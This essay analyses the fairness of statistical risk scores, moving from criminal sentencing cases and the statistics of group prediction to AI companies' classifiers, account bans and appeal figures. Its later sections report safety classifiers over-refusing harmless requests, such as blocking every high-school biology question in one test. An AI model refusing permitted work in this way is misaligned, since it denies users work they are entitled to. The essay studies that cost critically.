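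The most serious criticism is that the warnings don't let a defendant test the score. The law professor Danielle Citron wrote on the day of the ruling that Loomis had notice of his score, but that how Northpointe produced it remained a mystery. Freeman (2016) also argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's due process rights. A warning that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority defendants doesn't show whether, or by how much, it overrated a particular defendant's risk. One judge may ignore the score while another takes a point off, and the defendant can't show that either was right. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017.

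### Indiana and the case for scores

Indiana's courts had argued over the same issue several years earlier. In *Randell R. Rhodes, Jr. vs. State of Indiana* (2008), the Court of Appeals of Indiana reviewed the thirty-year sentence of a man who had pleaded guilty to dealing in cocaine. The trial judge had counted his score of 25 on the LSI-R, a 54-item questionnaire about risk and needs, as a reason for a harsher sentence. The appeal judges held that this was improper as a matter of law because a "sum of numbers" could not replace a judge's own evaluation of the evidence. The questionnaire also covered criminal history, education and employment, which the trial judge had already considered, so the same facts counted twice. The appeal judges doubted the value of some other items, such as leisure and recreation. They still upheld the sentence because they were confident the trial judge would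 have imposed it without the score.

Two years later, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court disapproved of that reasoning. Malenchik, who was 20, had admitted receiving stolen property and being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, in its high-risk category, and the trial judge mentioned the score twice before sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because his criminal record, dishonesty and failures on probation supported it independently of the score. It said that a score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance and must not set the length of a sentence. But it also said that judges may, "and if possible should", consider scores when deciding how someone serves a sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or what treatment to order.

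The rule can also work against defendants. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2010) reports that in a companion case, the court found no error in a judge's decision to disregard the defendant's score, because scores don't count as mitigating factors either.

The Indiana Supreme Court was more optimistic about the tools than Wisconsin's justices. It quoted research that statistical instruments predict risk more accurately than officers' clinical judgement, and it didn't object to scores repeating other evidence, since evidence at sentencing often overlaps. The defendant, Malenchik, had complained that his lawyer didn't get the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court answered that he had the results in the background report and could challenge them with contrary evidence or by criticising how the officer gave the test. It didn't explain how he could criticise the scoring without the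 sheets. Having the sheets matters more for the LSI-R than for a list of arrests, because the officer scoring it has to make subjective judgements about things like family life and attitudes.

The best defence of risk scores is that a judge without one still has to predict what the defendant will do, and no one can inspect the judge's intuition or measure how often it fails. Any distrust of COMPAS for its secrecy and error should therefore extend to unaided judges. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that decisions made without scores had often been left to intuition or to an officer's standard practice. ABA Criminal Justice (2026) makes the same case for using scores in pretrial release decisions, which can be inconsistent and subjective, and argues that standardised information may reduce unnecessary detention.

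I think this is a good argument for using some score, but not for using a secret one.

Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. A defendant could check such a simple model by hand. Judges have to give their reasons in open court, where a lawyer can respond to those reasons.

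### Canada and the duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service had used to assess him for psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous, and Ewert argued that nobody knew whether they worked for people like him. The results had influenced decisions about his security level, parole and escorted absences.

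In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken a law requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that its risk assessment tools might be inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research to check them. It had studied other tools for the same problem and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.

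The Supreme Court of Canada held that Ewert didn't have to prove the tools were wrong; the issue was whether the service had taken reasonable steps to check them. A lower court had ruled against him because his own expert thought cultural bias was likely but couldn't say whether its effect was trivial or serious. The Supreme Court said that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to do the research, and depending on the results it might have to stop. The government had defended the tools as objective and scientifically testable, which the court considered all the more reason to test them.

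Ewert's victory was narrow. His constitutional claims failed, partly because he couldn't show that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners. Two judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping. He would still have to bring a separate case to challenge any particular decision about him, according to *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff.

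### Two recent rulings

Indiana's judges still cite risk scores when they review long sentences. In *Andrew Rashawn Crossley v. State of Indiana* (August 2026), the Court of Appeals of Indiana upheld the maximum sentence, 22 years, for a man convicted of rape and child exploitation. The judges wrote that his scores "confirm the concern that he will reoffend". He hadn't objected to the scores, and his earlier sexual offence against a 15-year-old would probably have led to the same result. The judges were reviewing whether the whole sentence was inappropriate, which is a separate issue from whether a score is an aggravating circumstance. Still, they used the scores to help justify the sentence's length and didn't mention the 2010 ruling that scores should not determine how long a sentence is.

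*State v. Alfonzo Morales* (2025), a decision of the Court of Appeals of Wisconsin, suggests that a defendant would struggle to enforce the limits on COMPAS, although it did not involve risk scores and is not a precedent. Morales said that the judge had punished him for staying silent. The court applied an existing test that required him to show, by clear and convincing evidence from the transcript, that an improper factor was "the sole cause of a harsher sentence". If courts apply that test to COMPAS, a sentence based heavily on a score will stand as long as the transcript also contains a bad criminal record, as it usually will.

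### Do the conditions work for access restrictions?

Even these modest limits depend on the protections of a courtroom. Loomis had admitted two crimes, had a lawyer, heard the judge's reasons, and appealed. A user flagged by an AI company may have no lawyer, explanation, or appeal, and may have done nothing wrong. But losing access to a chatbot is far less serious than six years in prison, and a company can restore an account in minutes.

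Taken literally, the rule that a score may not be determinative would forbid most of what AI companies do with risk scores. When Anthropic's classifier sends a biology question to a weaker model, it does so based on the score alone. The expense of having someone read every such question would far outweigh the harm from mistakes, so the rule makes little sense there, though it does for permanent bans. OpenAI already follows the rule in cases involving violence, but may not when it blocks developers' customers, and it currently can't lift those blocks. A seven-day suspension falls in between, and a quick review afterwards may be enough.

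The requirement of independent reasons is harder for a company's reviewer to satisfy than for a judge. A judge can consider a score alongside a conviction and a record of failed supervision, while the reviewer often has only the conversation that produced the score. By reading it, the reviewer may recognise a scene from a novel where the classifier detected a threat, but will gain no new facts. The Indiana appeal judges' complaint about counting the same evidence twice therefore applies more strongly to these reviews than it did to sentencing. The new evidence that is easiest to obtain is usually the user's own explanation, which companies tend to get only on appeal. Where a warning wouldn't help someone cause harm, a company could ask for that explanation before imposing a permanent ban.

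Written cautions help only when the reader has discretion. Software that blocks every request above a threshold can't give a score less weight because of a warning, so the company has to account for the tool's weaknesses when it sets the threshold and chooses the restriction. Written cautions could help human reviewers, especially if the cautions are specific. A note that a classifier often flags professional security testers would be more useful than Wisconsin's general statement that studies have raised questions.

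The Wisconsin court's warning about using a tool for a purpose its makers didn't intend applies almost unchanged to banning users over classifier flags. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable's cybersecurity classifier a wide safety margin, so a flag from it is poor evidence that the user is malicious. A company that counted such flags towards a ban would be using a threshold it chose for a mild restriction to justify a severe one.

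The Canadian duty to check the tools may be the most useful of these rules for AI companies. A banned user can't prove that a classifier is less accurate for, say, people who write in Tagalog or test software for a living, but the company has the records to find out. Under the Canadian approach, the user would only need to raise a credible concern, and the company would then have to investigate. One investigation could correct thousands of mistakes that are each too small to justify a hearing. Someone wrongly flagged by a well-tested classifier would still need an appeal.

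## Can a prediction drawn from a group be fair to an individual?

A company that tests its classifier carefully might find that 30% of the accounts it flags are harmful, but still not know which ones. Someone among the harmless 70% could complain of not being treated as an individual, which can mean at least three things. They may mean that a group's rate reveals too little about any one member. They may mean that people shouldn't suffer for what others like them have done, however accurate the prediction. Or they may mean that the score flags harmless people of one race, sex or nationality more often than harmless people of another. These objections call for different remedies. For example, better data can make a prediction more accurate, but it doesn't address the objection that people shouldn't suffer for what others have done.

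### From a group rate to one person

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a 12-item checklist that sorts offenders into nine categories of risk. In one sample, 41 of the 116 people in category five, or 35%, committed further violence. If Jones scores in category five, how much can we infer about Jones from that rate?

In a much-cited 2007 critique of risk assessment tools, the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that the rate for a risk category reveals almost nothing about any one person in it. For one category, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%, meaning a range that should contain the true rate for everyone who scores in that category. For a single member, the interval was 3% to 91%. They concluded that margins this wide made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

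To get the second interval, they took a standard formula for group rates, entered a sample size of one and left the rate at 35%. The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that no sample of one could have a 35% rate, because one person either reoffends or doesn't. The formula also relies on an approximation that fails for tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, a supposed 95% interval based on one person contains it only 80% of the time. Changing the sample size also can't turn the result into an estimate about Jones, because the formula estimates the rate for a group.

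More fundamentally, they argue that the data contain no information about Jones's own risk, if he has one that differs from the group's. They imagine two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If you pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. The probabilities would still match if you picked two thousand people. To tell the populations apart, you would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as a doctor can with migraines, but a court can't keep releasing the same prisoner to see how often he reoffends. So nobody can use this kind of data to calculate the interval that Hart and his colleagues wanted, or to show that it is wide.

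Imrey and Dawid therefore call a VRAG score "individualized" but not "individual". Facts about Jones determine which number Jones gets, but the number comes entirely from data about other people.

The tools can still be useful. If courts can separate a group with a high rate of violence from a group with a low one, they can prevent more violence while locking up fewer harmless people, even if nobody ever learns which decisions were right. Insurers make money in the same way. But the benefit goes to society as a whole, and Jones may reasonably ask how well the tool separates people before accepting a longer sentence based on its score.

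The law professor Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, makes a better version of the statistical objection that avoids the faulty intervals. For example, from a simulated sample of 400 people, she estimated that the average height of women was between 64.5 and 65.3 inches, but the 95% range for the next woman was 59.5 to 70.3 inches. A bigger sample would narrow the range for the average but barely change the range for one woman. Starr agrees that a range for one person isn't useful for a yes-or-no outcome like reoffending, because it nearly always runs from 0 to 1.

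She uses a measure called the AUC instead. It is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool would achieve 1. The best published tools for reoffending reached about 0.75, and many studies reported about 0.65. Guessing whether someone is taller than average from their sex alone achieves 0.825. The statistical objection is to weak predictions, so it would lose most of its force against a classifier that separated people well.

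AI companies have one advantage over courts, because an account can send thousands of requests. If 400 of an account's last 1,000 messages were spam, the company can base its prediction on that account's own spam rate. The advantage disappears for rare and terrible harms, such as building a biological weapon. These happen too rarely for an account to have a rate of its own, so the company has to rely on the account's resemblance to others.

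### Which group?

A precise group rate helps only if it comes from a relevant group, and everyone belongs to many groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Suppose a pharmacologist has a university email address and pays for an AI service with a prepaid card. The company has found abuse on 8% of accounts that use prepaid cards and on 0.1% of accounts with university addresses. Both figures are correct and apply to her, but the first is eighty times the second.

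The company could look only at accounts with both features, but it may have just 20 of those. If one of the 20 was abusive, the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. Adding more facts about the pharmacologist makes the group more like her but also smaller, until she is the only member and there is no rate to use. A statistical model can use data from people who share only some of her features by assuming that features combine in a regular way, for example that each one adds a fixed amount to the score. This usually works, but it works worst for people with unusual combinations of features, such as the pharmacologist.

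*Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) describes how this problem arose in the case of Charles Shonubi, who smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips. The trial court knew how much he carried on only one of them, so it multiplied that amount by eight. After he appealed, prosecutors estimated the total from the amounts seized from other smugglers who used the same method and were caught at the same airport. The appeal court rejected that estimate too, because the figures described drug trafficking in general "and not … Shonubi specifically". Prosecutors could also have chosen smugglers of his age or from his home country, and might have got a different total each time.

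Whoever picks a model's features also chooses which group a person is compared with. Accuracy can guide that choice, but the builder also decides which facts to collect. A company that records how people pay but not what they do for a living has already grouped a pharmacologist who uses prepaid cards with other people who pay that way.

### Paying for what other people did

The moral objection would hold even if the predictions were perfectly accurate. Starr criticises sentencing tools that count poverty, youth, sex or a bad neighbourhood against a defendant. Under one scheme in Missouri, a 20-year-old who left high school early and has no job cannot be rated below "average" risk, even with a clean record and a fairly minor offence. In her view, the state is telling judges to give poor people longer sentences because they are poor. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, adds that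 parental neglect and experience of domestic violence can raise a score, so some people face harsher treatment partly because of what others did to them.

Starr finds legal support in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which concerned a law that made young men wait longer than young women to buy certain alcoholic drinks. The state's figures showed that police arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women, but the Supreme Court struck the law down. Starr concludes that where the Constitution restricts a classification such as sex, a true generalisation about the group is not enough to justify it. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin court's view that COMPAS could use gender because this made it more accurate.

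She does not object to counting a defendant's past crimes, and she cites a 1987 study by Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner which suggests that criminal history might be enough for prediction. In their data, chance alone would predict 57% of outcomes correctly. A model that included details of the crime and the criminal record reached 70%, and adding facts such as education, employment and marital status did not improve it. This is only one study, and an old one, but if its result held generally, a court could meet much of the moral objection by leaving those facts out, without losing accuracy.

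Jorgensen asks what a right to individual treatment could be a right *to*. It can't simply be a right to a more personal decision, because a model with hundreds of inputs tailors its output more finely than most judges do. Nor can it only be a right to the presumption that you obey the law, since a convicted defendant has lost that presumption and still seems to have some claim at sentencing. Jorgensen's answer is that people are entitled to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the law. If some members of a group commit crimes, that doesn't weaken the other members' claim to be left alone. A factor used to predict crime must then meet three conditions:

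- people can deliberately control it, so that a law-abiding person has a real chance of avoiding it;
- the public knows that officials use it, and roughly how;
- any burden that people can't avoid is outweighed by benefits to those same people, not just to society as a whole.

These conditions rule out predictions based on age, sex, race or signs of disadvantage such as income, education and neighbourhood. They allow predictions based on acts like buying a large quantity of ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs. Jorgensen thinks prediction is easiest to justify for white-collar crime, where the suspects are mostly well off and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, builds on this account but goes further, arguing that nobody should be punished because of a prediction.

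Defenders of statistics reply that every judgment about a person involves generalising. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed this argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Even evidence that seems entirely about one person depends on experience with others. A jury trusts a fingerprint because fingerprints have been reliable in other cases, and a judge who worries about a defendant's three burglaries relies on what other burglars did next. Starr quotes a blunter version from the psychologist Paul Meehl. If a clinician insists that this case is different from those in the table, Meehl wrote, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different"?

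Meehl and a colleague also offered a thought experiment in which you have to play Russian roulette once, with a revolver that holds either one bullet or five. The odds matter even though you play only once. Starr accepts this but doubts that it justifies sentencing tools. The number of bullets is the only fact that matters in the game, whereas the facts a sentencing tool uses leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Treating a person as dangerous can also harm them, which is not a concern with a gun.

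Schauer is right that a score isn't unfair just because it is statistical, since a judge's intuition is also a generalisation. But it doesn't follow that all generalisations are equally fair. Living in a poor postcode may predict a future burglary as well as three past burglaries do, but the defendant committed those burglaries and may never have had a chance to move away. Jorgensen's conditions draw that distinction while accepting that no one can avoid relying on statistics.

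### A conditional defence

In *Principles of Risk Assessment* (2018), the law professor Slobogin assumes that judges may consider risk and asks what standards a tool must meet to be used in court. First, it should measure the risk that is legally relevant. The original research on the VRAG, a violence risk tool, counted a simple assault as violence and followed people for seven years, so a high score is a poor reason to lengthen a sentence that would end well before seven years. Second, the tool should be tested on people like the defendant and reach an AUC of about 0.75. Third, it should never use race, and should use facts other than crimes only if they appreciably improve its predictions. Slobogin would probably keep age and sex but drop marital status and employment. He also wants defendants to be able to present evidence that they are less dangerous than their score suggests.

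He concedes that few existing tools would pass. Even in the group that OxRec, one of the better ones, classed as high-risk, 40% of people did not commit a violent offence within two years.

The 0.75 figure is the least convincing part of Slobogin's scheme. He takes it from the legal standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, which lawyers often translate as 75% certainty. But the AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, and if harm is rare enough, a tool can rank well even when most of the people it flags are harmless. His rule for the police is more useful because it concerns the share of flagged people who are involved in serious crime. He suggests that this share should be perhaps 30% before officers stop and frisk someone, at least 50% before they track someone for weeks, and high before they make an arrest. An AI company could adopt a similar scale, with a low requirement for a fallback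 and a much higher one for a ban.

Slobogin and Starr also disagree about what judges will do with the scores. Slobogin (2024) argues that preventive sentencing, done properly, should greatly reduce the number of people in prison. Starr ran a small experiment with two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime. Participants who saw only the facts gave the longer sentence to the more blameworthy defendant, while those who also saw risk scores gave it to the one with the higher score. The participants weren't judges and the cases weren't real, so this is weak evidence about courts. But it suggests that a score can change how much weight people give to risk as well as how accurately they estimate it.

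### Why mistakes fall unevenly

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to figures Jorgensen cites, among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had wrongly rated 40.4% of Black defendants as likely to reoffend, but only 25.4% of white defendants. It missed 47.9% of white reoffenders and 30.9% of Black reoffenders. The company behind COMPAS answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both races. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a 2020 article, explains that both sides were right, because they were using different definitions of fairness and COMPAS could not satisfy both.

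In an invented example, a tool rates 100 people from each of two groups as high or low risk. Fifty people in group A will reoffend, compared with 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Harmless people rated high | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
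| Reoffenders rated low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The tool is equally calibrated, meaning a rating corresponds to the same risk in either group. A defendant rated "high" has a 60% chance of reoffending, whichever group they belong to. But a member of group A who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get that rating as a member of group B who would not reoffend.

No adjustment can remove the gap while keeping the ratings equally calibrated. Let p be a group's base rate, h the share of people rated high who reoffend, and l the share of people rated low who do. If h and l are the same for both groups, then each group's false positive rate is

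(1 − h)(p − l) / [(h − l)(1 − p)].

This false positive rate rises with p, so two groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates unless h is 1, meaning that a high rating is never wrong. Suppose the operator raises the threshold for group A until only 14% of its harmless members are rated high. The people who stay in the high category will tend to be the riskiest, and those who move down will make the low category riskier, so each rating will indicate a different level of risk in A than in B. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version in 2016, for scores with any number of levels. Alexandra Chouldechova published a closely related result the next year.

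Calibration still matters to fairness, because a group's false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated more fairly. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* points out that the police could lower the rate for Black defendants by arresting more low-risk Black people. In the example, if they arrested another 50 harmless members of group A and the tool rated them all low risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 60% to 30%, even though nobody would be better off and 50 people would have been arrested needlessly.

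Calibration can mislead too, because researchers measure it against arrests, not crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a score that predicts those arrests perfectly will look well calibrated. Slobogin accepts that his defence of COMPAS on this point depends on whether the difference in base rates is real or partly a product of biased policing. The mathematics shows that somebody has to choose between the two kinds of fairness, but the choice itself should depend on what the score is for. There is a strong case for giving the false positive rate more weight when a false positive means years in prison than when it means a slightly worse answer from a chatbot.

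### When equally good models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If two models each classify 900 out of 1,000 people correctly, each is wrong about 100, but not necessarily the same 100, so they could disagree about as many as 200. Less accurate tools can disagree even more. Jorgensen reports that COMPAS, which can draw on up to 137 facts about a person, is right roughly two-thirds of the time, and that a simple model with seven facts does about as well. Two such tools could disagree about as many as two-thirds of defendants, though in practice they will disagree much less often because they rely on many of the same facts. When they do disagree, Imrey and Dawid, who defend the statistics behind these tools, acknowledge that there may be no objective reason to prefer one.

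For a person in the disputed group, the flag may depend on which model the company happened to train, or even on the random numbers that started the training. Another model with an equally good record would have let them through, so the company can't defend the flag by saying its model is more accurate. One remedy is to train several good models and treat disagreement among them as a reason for doubt. A company could run all of them before it bans anyone and send split decisions to a reviewer. This takes more computing and staff time, so it makes little sense when the only consequence is a single refused request.

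Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision isn't necessarily a serious wrong to the person who receives it, but that it becomes a problem when one arbitrary model shuts the same person out everywhere. A good applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can try elsewhere. If ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same screening software, the chance is one in ten, even though the average employer is no less accurate than before.

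This argument applies to AI services because many apps run on the same few companies' models. A scientist whose way of writing sets off OpenAI's classifier could be blocked in every app that uses the same model. Competing companies with different classifiers give such people a second chance. If the companies shared one classifier or one list of banned users, they would catch more of the determined criminals but make each mistake much harder to escape. A shared system therefore needs a better appeals process than a single company's system does.

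### Three access cases

A toxicologist's questions may go to a weaker model because of their topic, as still happened with Fable 5 after Anthropic narrowed its biology block. The moral objection has little force here, because the toxicologist chose to send the question, the company discloses the switch, and the loss is small. The outcome looks wrong because of the reference class. The classifier groups the question with similar questions, while the toxicologist would rather be compared with other toxicologists, hardly any of whom want to poison anyone. Trusted access solves this by giving the company a fact that the text doesn't contain. The objection gets stronger if the company counts flags towards a ban, because the toxicologist's job is the innocent cause of all their flags.

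A customer who loses access because OpenAI cuts off a developer's whole organisation has a different complaint. OpenAI may not have made any prediction about this customer, and better statistics wouldn't help. The customer is being punished for what somebody else did, which Jorgensen's principle condemns. The customer also had no control, since the developer decided not to attach a safety identifier to each request. Cutting everyone off might be reasonable for a few hours if an attack is under way and nobody can tell who is behind it. After that, OpenAI ought to help the developer find the culprit and let the others back in. If several apps rely on the same model and only one is cut off, the customer can at least switch to another.

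Finally, suppose a company's fraud model raises a user's score because of their country or because they pay with a prepaid card. The objection about protected groups matters most here, because country is closely tied to nationality and ethnicity, and people without a bank account can't easily choose another way to pay. The company's records may also exaggerate the risk. If 1% of accounts in each of two countries are abusive, but staff investigate half the accounts from one country and a tenth of those from the other, they will confirm abuse at five times the rate in the first country. A model fitted to those records will rate users there as five times as risky. Checking the model's calibration against the same records won't reveal the mistake. To find it, the company would have to investigate a random sample of accounts from both countries.

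Predictive multiplicity helps this user because, if the company can train a model that is about as accurate without country or payment method, it has no good reason to keep the one that uses them. If accuracy drops a lot, the company could keep using them under Slobogin's approach, but Jorgensen's conditions, if they extend beyond criminal law, would probably forbid it for anything serious. A sensible compromise is to let country or payment method trigger only a mild step, such as an identity check, which a harmless user can pass by providing their own information.

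## How often are the flags wrong?

A harmless user loses little from an identity check but may lose a lot from a ban, so it matters what share of flagged users are harmless. Neither OpenAI's test results nor Anthropic's ban statistics give that share. The share depends on how good the classifier is, but often even more on how rare the harm is.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false flags

Suppose an AI service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 malicious users and 9,999 harmless ones. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are malicious, is 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%.

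A flag is still informative because it raises the chance that a user is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That could justify a closer look, though not a ban. If 10,000 of the million users were malicious, the same classifier would flag 9,900 malicious users and 9,900 harmless ones, so half its flags would be right. A classifier that is good enough for spam, which is common, may therefore not be good enough for weapons, which are rare. With only 100 malicious users, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 10,000 for half the flags to be right.

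The company could add a second check for flagged users, one that catches 95% of the malicious and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's, about 94 malicious users and 100 harmless ones will fail both, and the positive predictive value rises to about 48%. The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of malicious users flagged ÷ share of harmless users flagged).

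The classifier multiplies the odds by 99, and the second check multiplies them by 95. A third check as good as the second would bring the positive predictive value to about 99%, so adding checks looks like an easy solution.

### When two checks make the same mistake

Harmless users who trigger the classifier are usually more likely than other harmless users to trigger the second check, but the calculation assumes they are not. A biologist who works on toxins triggers the classifier by writing about toxins, and the second check is applied to the same text. The table shows how the results in the example change as the overlap between the two checks' false flags grows.

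| Chance that a harmless user flagged by the classifier also fails the second check | Harmless users who fail both | Share of users failing both who are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 48% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In every row, the second check could have a false positive rate of 1% among all harmless users, so a company that tests each check separately can't tell which row describes its system.

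OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate our safeguards". This should help with mistakes that come from quirks of the training, but less with harmless requests that really do look dangerous.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that the errors of two checks can overlap a lot. The check on users' prompts caught 87.7% of the dangerous biology examples, and the check on the model's answers caught 89.7%. If their misses were independent, only 1.3% would have got past both. The combined system missed 5.2%, four times as many. For cybersecurity, independent misses would have let 5.1% through, but the system missed 19.4%. These figures cover missed dangers on a deliberately hard test, and false flags might overlap more or less. OpenAI could find out by running the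 same comparison on harmless requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* already reports a similar measurement for dangerous content, showing how many rule-breaking images the prompt check catches after the image check has missed them.

False flags also cluster by subject. A small independent study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 in virology, 9 in chemistry and 8 in medicine, but none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered every question. The overall false positive rate was 36%, but rates for individual subjects ranged from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for someone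 who asks mostly about one subject.

This test covers one configuration, probably from before August, when Anthropic narrowed the biology block to let schoolwork through. It is also small. A classifier that blocks 95% of biology questions could easily block 15 in a row, and one that blocks 3% of philosophy questions could easily let 15 through. Among a million users, a 3% false positive rate would mean about 30,000 false flags. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to send around 3,000 harmless requests without a single block.

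Repeated flags on one account raise the same difficulty. If a would-be poisoner trips the classifier on 90% of days and a toxicologist trips it on 70%, each flagged day multiplies the odds that the user is the poisoner by only 1.3, and ten in a row multiply them by about 12. A company that treated every flag as independent evidence, and multiplied the odds by 99 each time, would be 99% sure of the toxicologist's guilt after three days. A careful poisoner might even trip the classifier less often than the toxicologist, in which case more flags would be evidence of innocence. It would be fairer to compare the account with others doing similar work, and to count different reasons for suspicion instead of flags.

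### What the 2026 tests measured

Developers usually report recall, the share of harmful examples that a system catches. Recall is useful for judging safety, but a system that flagged everybody would have perfect recall. To judge the flags, we also need the false positive rate.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes rates of correct and mistaken refusals from SecureBio, an outside group that tested the biology safeguards. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its false positive rate, the share of benign requests it refused, also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. (SecureBio counted both outright blocks and evasive answers as refusals.) In OpenAI's own test of the model without its monitors, refusals of benign biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Across all subjects, however, OpenAI found that Astra was less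 likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful and real requests resembled SecureBio's, the share of refusals that were correct would have fallen from about 6% to under 2%. Astra could still be the better system, because a mistaken refusal does little harm and a missed weapons request could do a great deal. But each refusal would be weaker evidence against the user, so a company that bans people after a fixed number of refusals would need to raise that number when it adopts a system like Astra.

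OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* uses a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, another name for positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

These models, which resemble the slower one in OpenAI's two-stage check, scored between 79% and 83% on two public tests of content moderation. Precision depends on how many of the test examples are harmful, so a model whose flags are right about four times in five on a test can be right far less often where harm is rarer. Suppose half of the test examples are harmful, and a model has 80% precision and 80% recall. It then flags 20% of the harmless examples. At those rates, only about one in 2,500 of its flags would be right among the million users above.

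### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Counts of bans and appeals are the closest thing to public evidence about mistakes on real accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The table also includes figures for late 2024 from Anthropic (2025) and for early 2025 from a later Anthropic (2025) update.

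| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals ÷ bans | Overturned ÷ appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and overturned 25 times as many bans. The overturn rate more than tripled, while the appeal rate hardly changed. The last column can't be read as an error rate, and dividing the 42,000 overturned bans by the total of 11.4 million doesn't show that only 0.37% of the bans were wrong.

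The main difficulty is that we don't know who appeals. Let e be the share of bans that are wrong, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed. If reviewers never reinstate someone who deserved the ban, then

overturned ÷ bans = e × a × s.

If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.37% of bans would be wrong. If one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and half of those won, the rate would be 7.4%, or about 840,000 accounts. If one in twenty appealed and a quarter of those won, it would be 29%. All three rates fit the published figures equally well.

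We also don't know how many of the banned accounts belonged to real people. Somebody who opens thousands of fake accounts probably won't appeal every ban. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were fake and nobody appealed for them, then 28% of the remaining users appealed, and Anthropic overturned 3% of their bans. Still, if nearly all the extra bans in 2026 were on fake accounts, the appeal rate should have dropped. It didn't, so either many of the extra bans affected people who cared about their accounts, or owners of fake accounts appealed too.

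The total also includes bans unrelated to predicted harm, such as those for signing up from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason.

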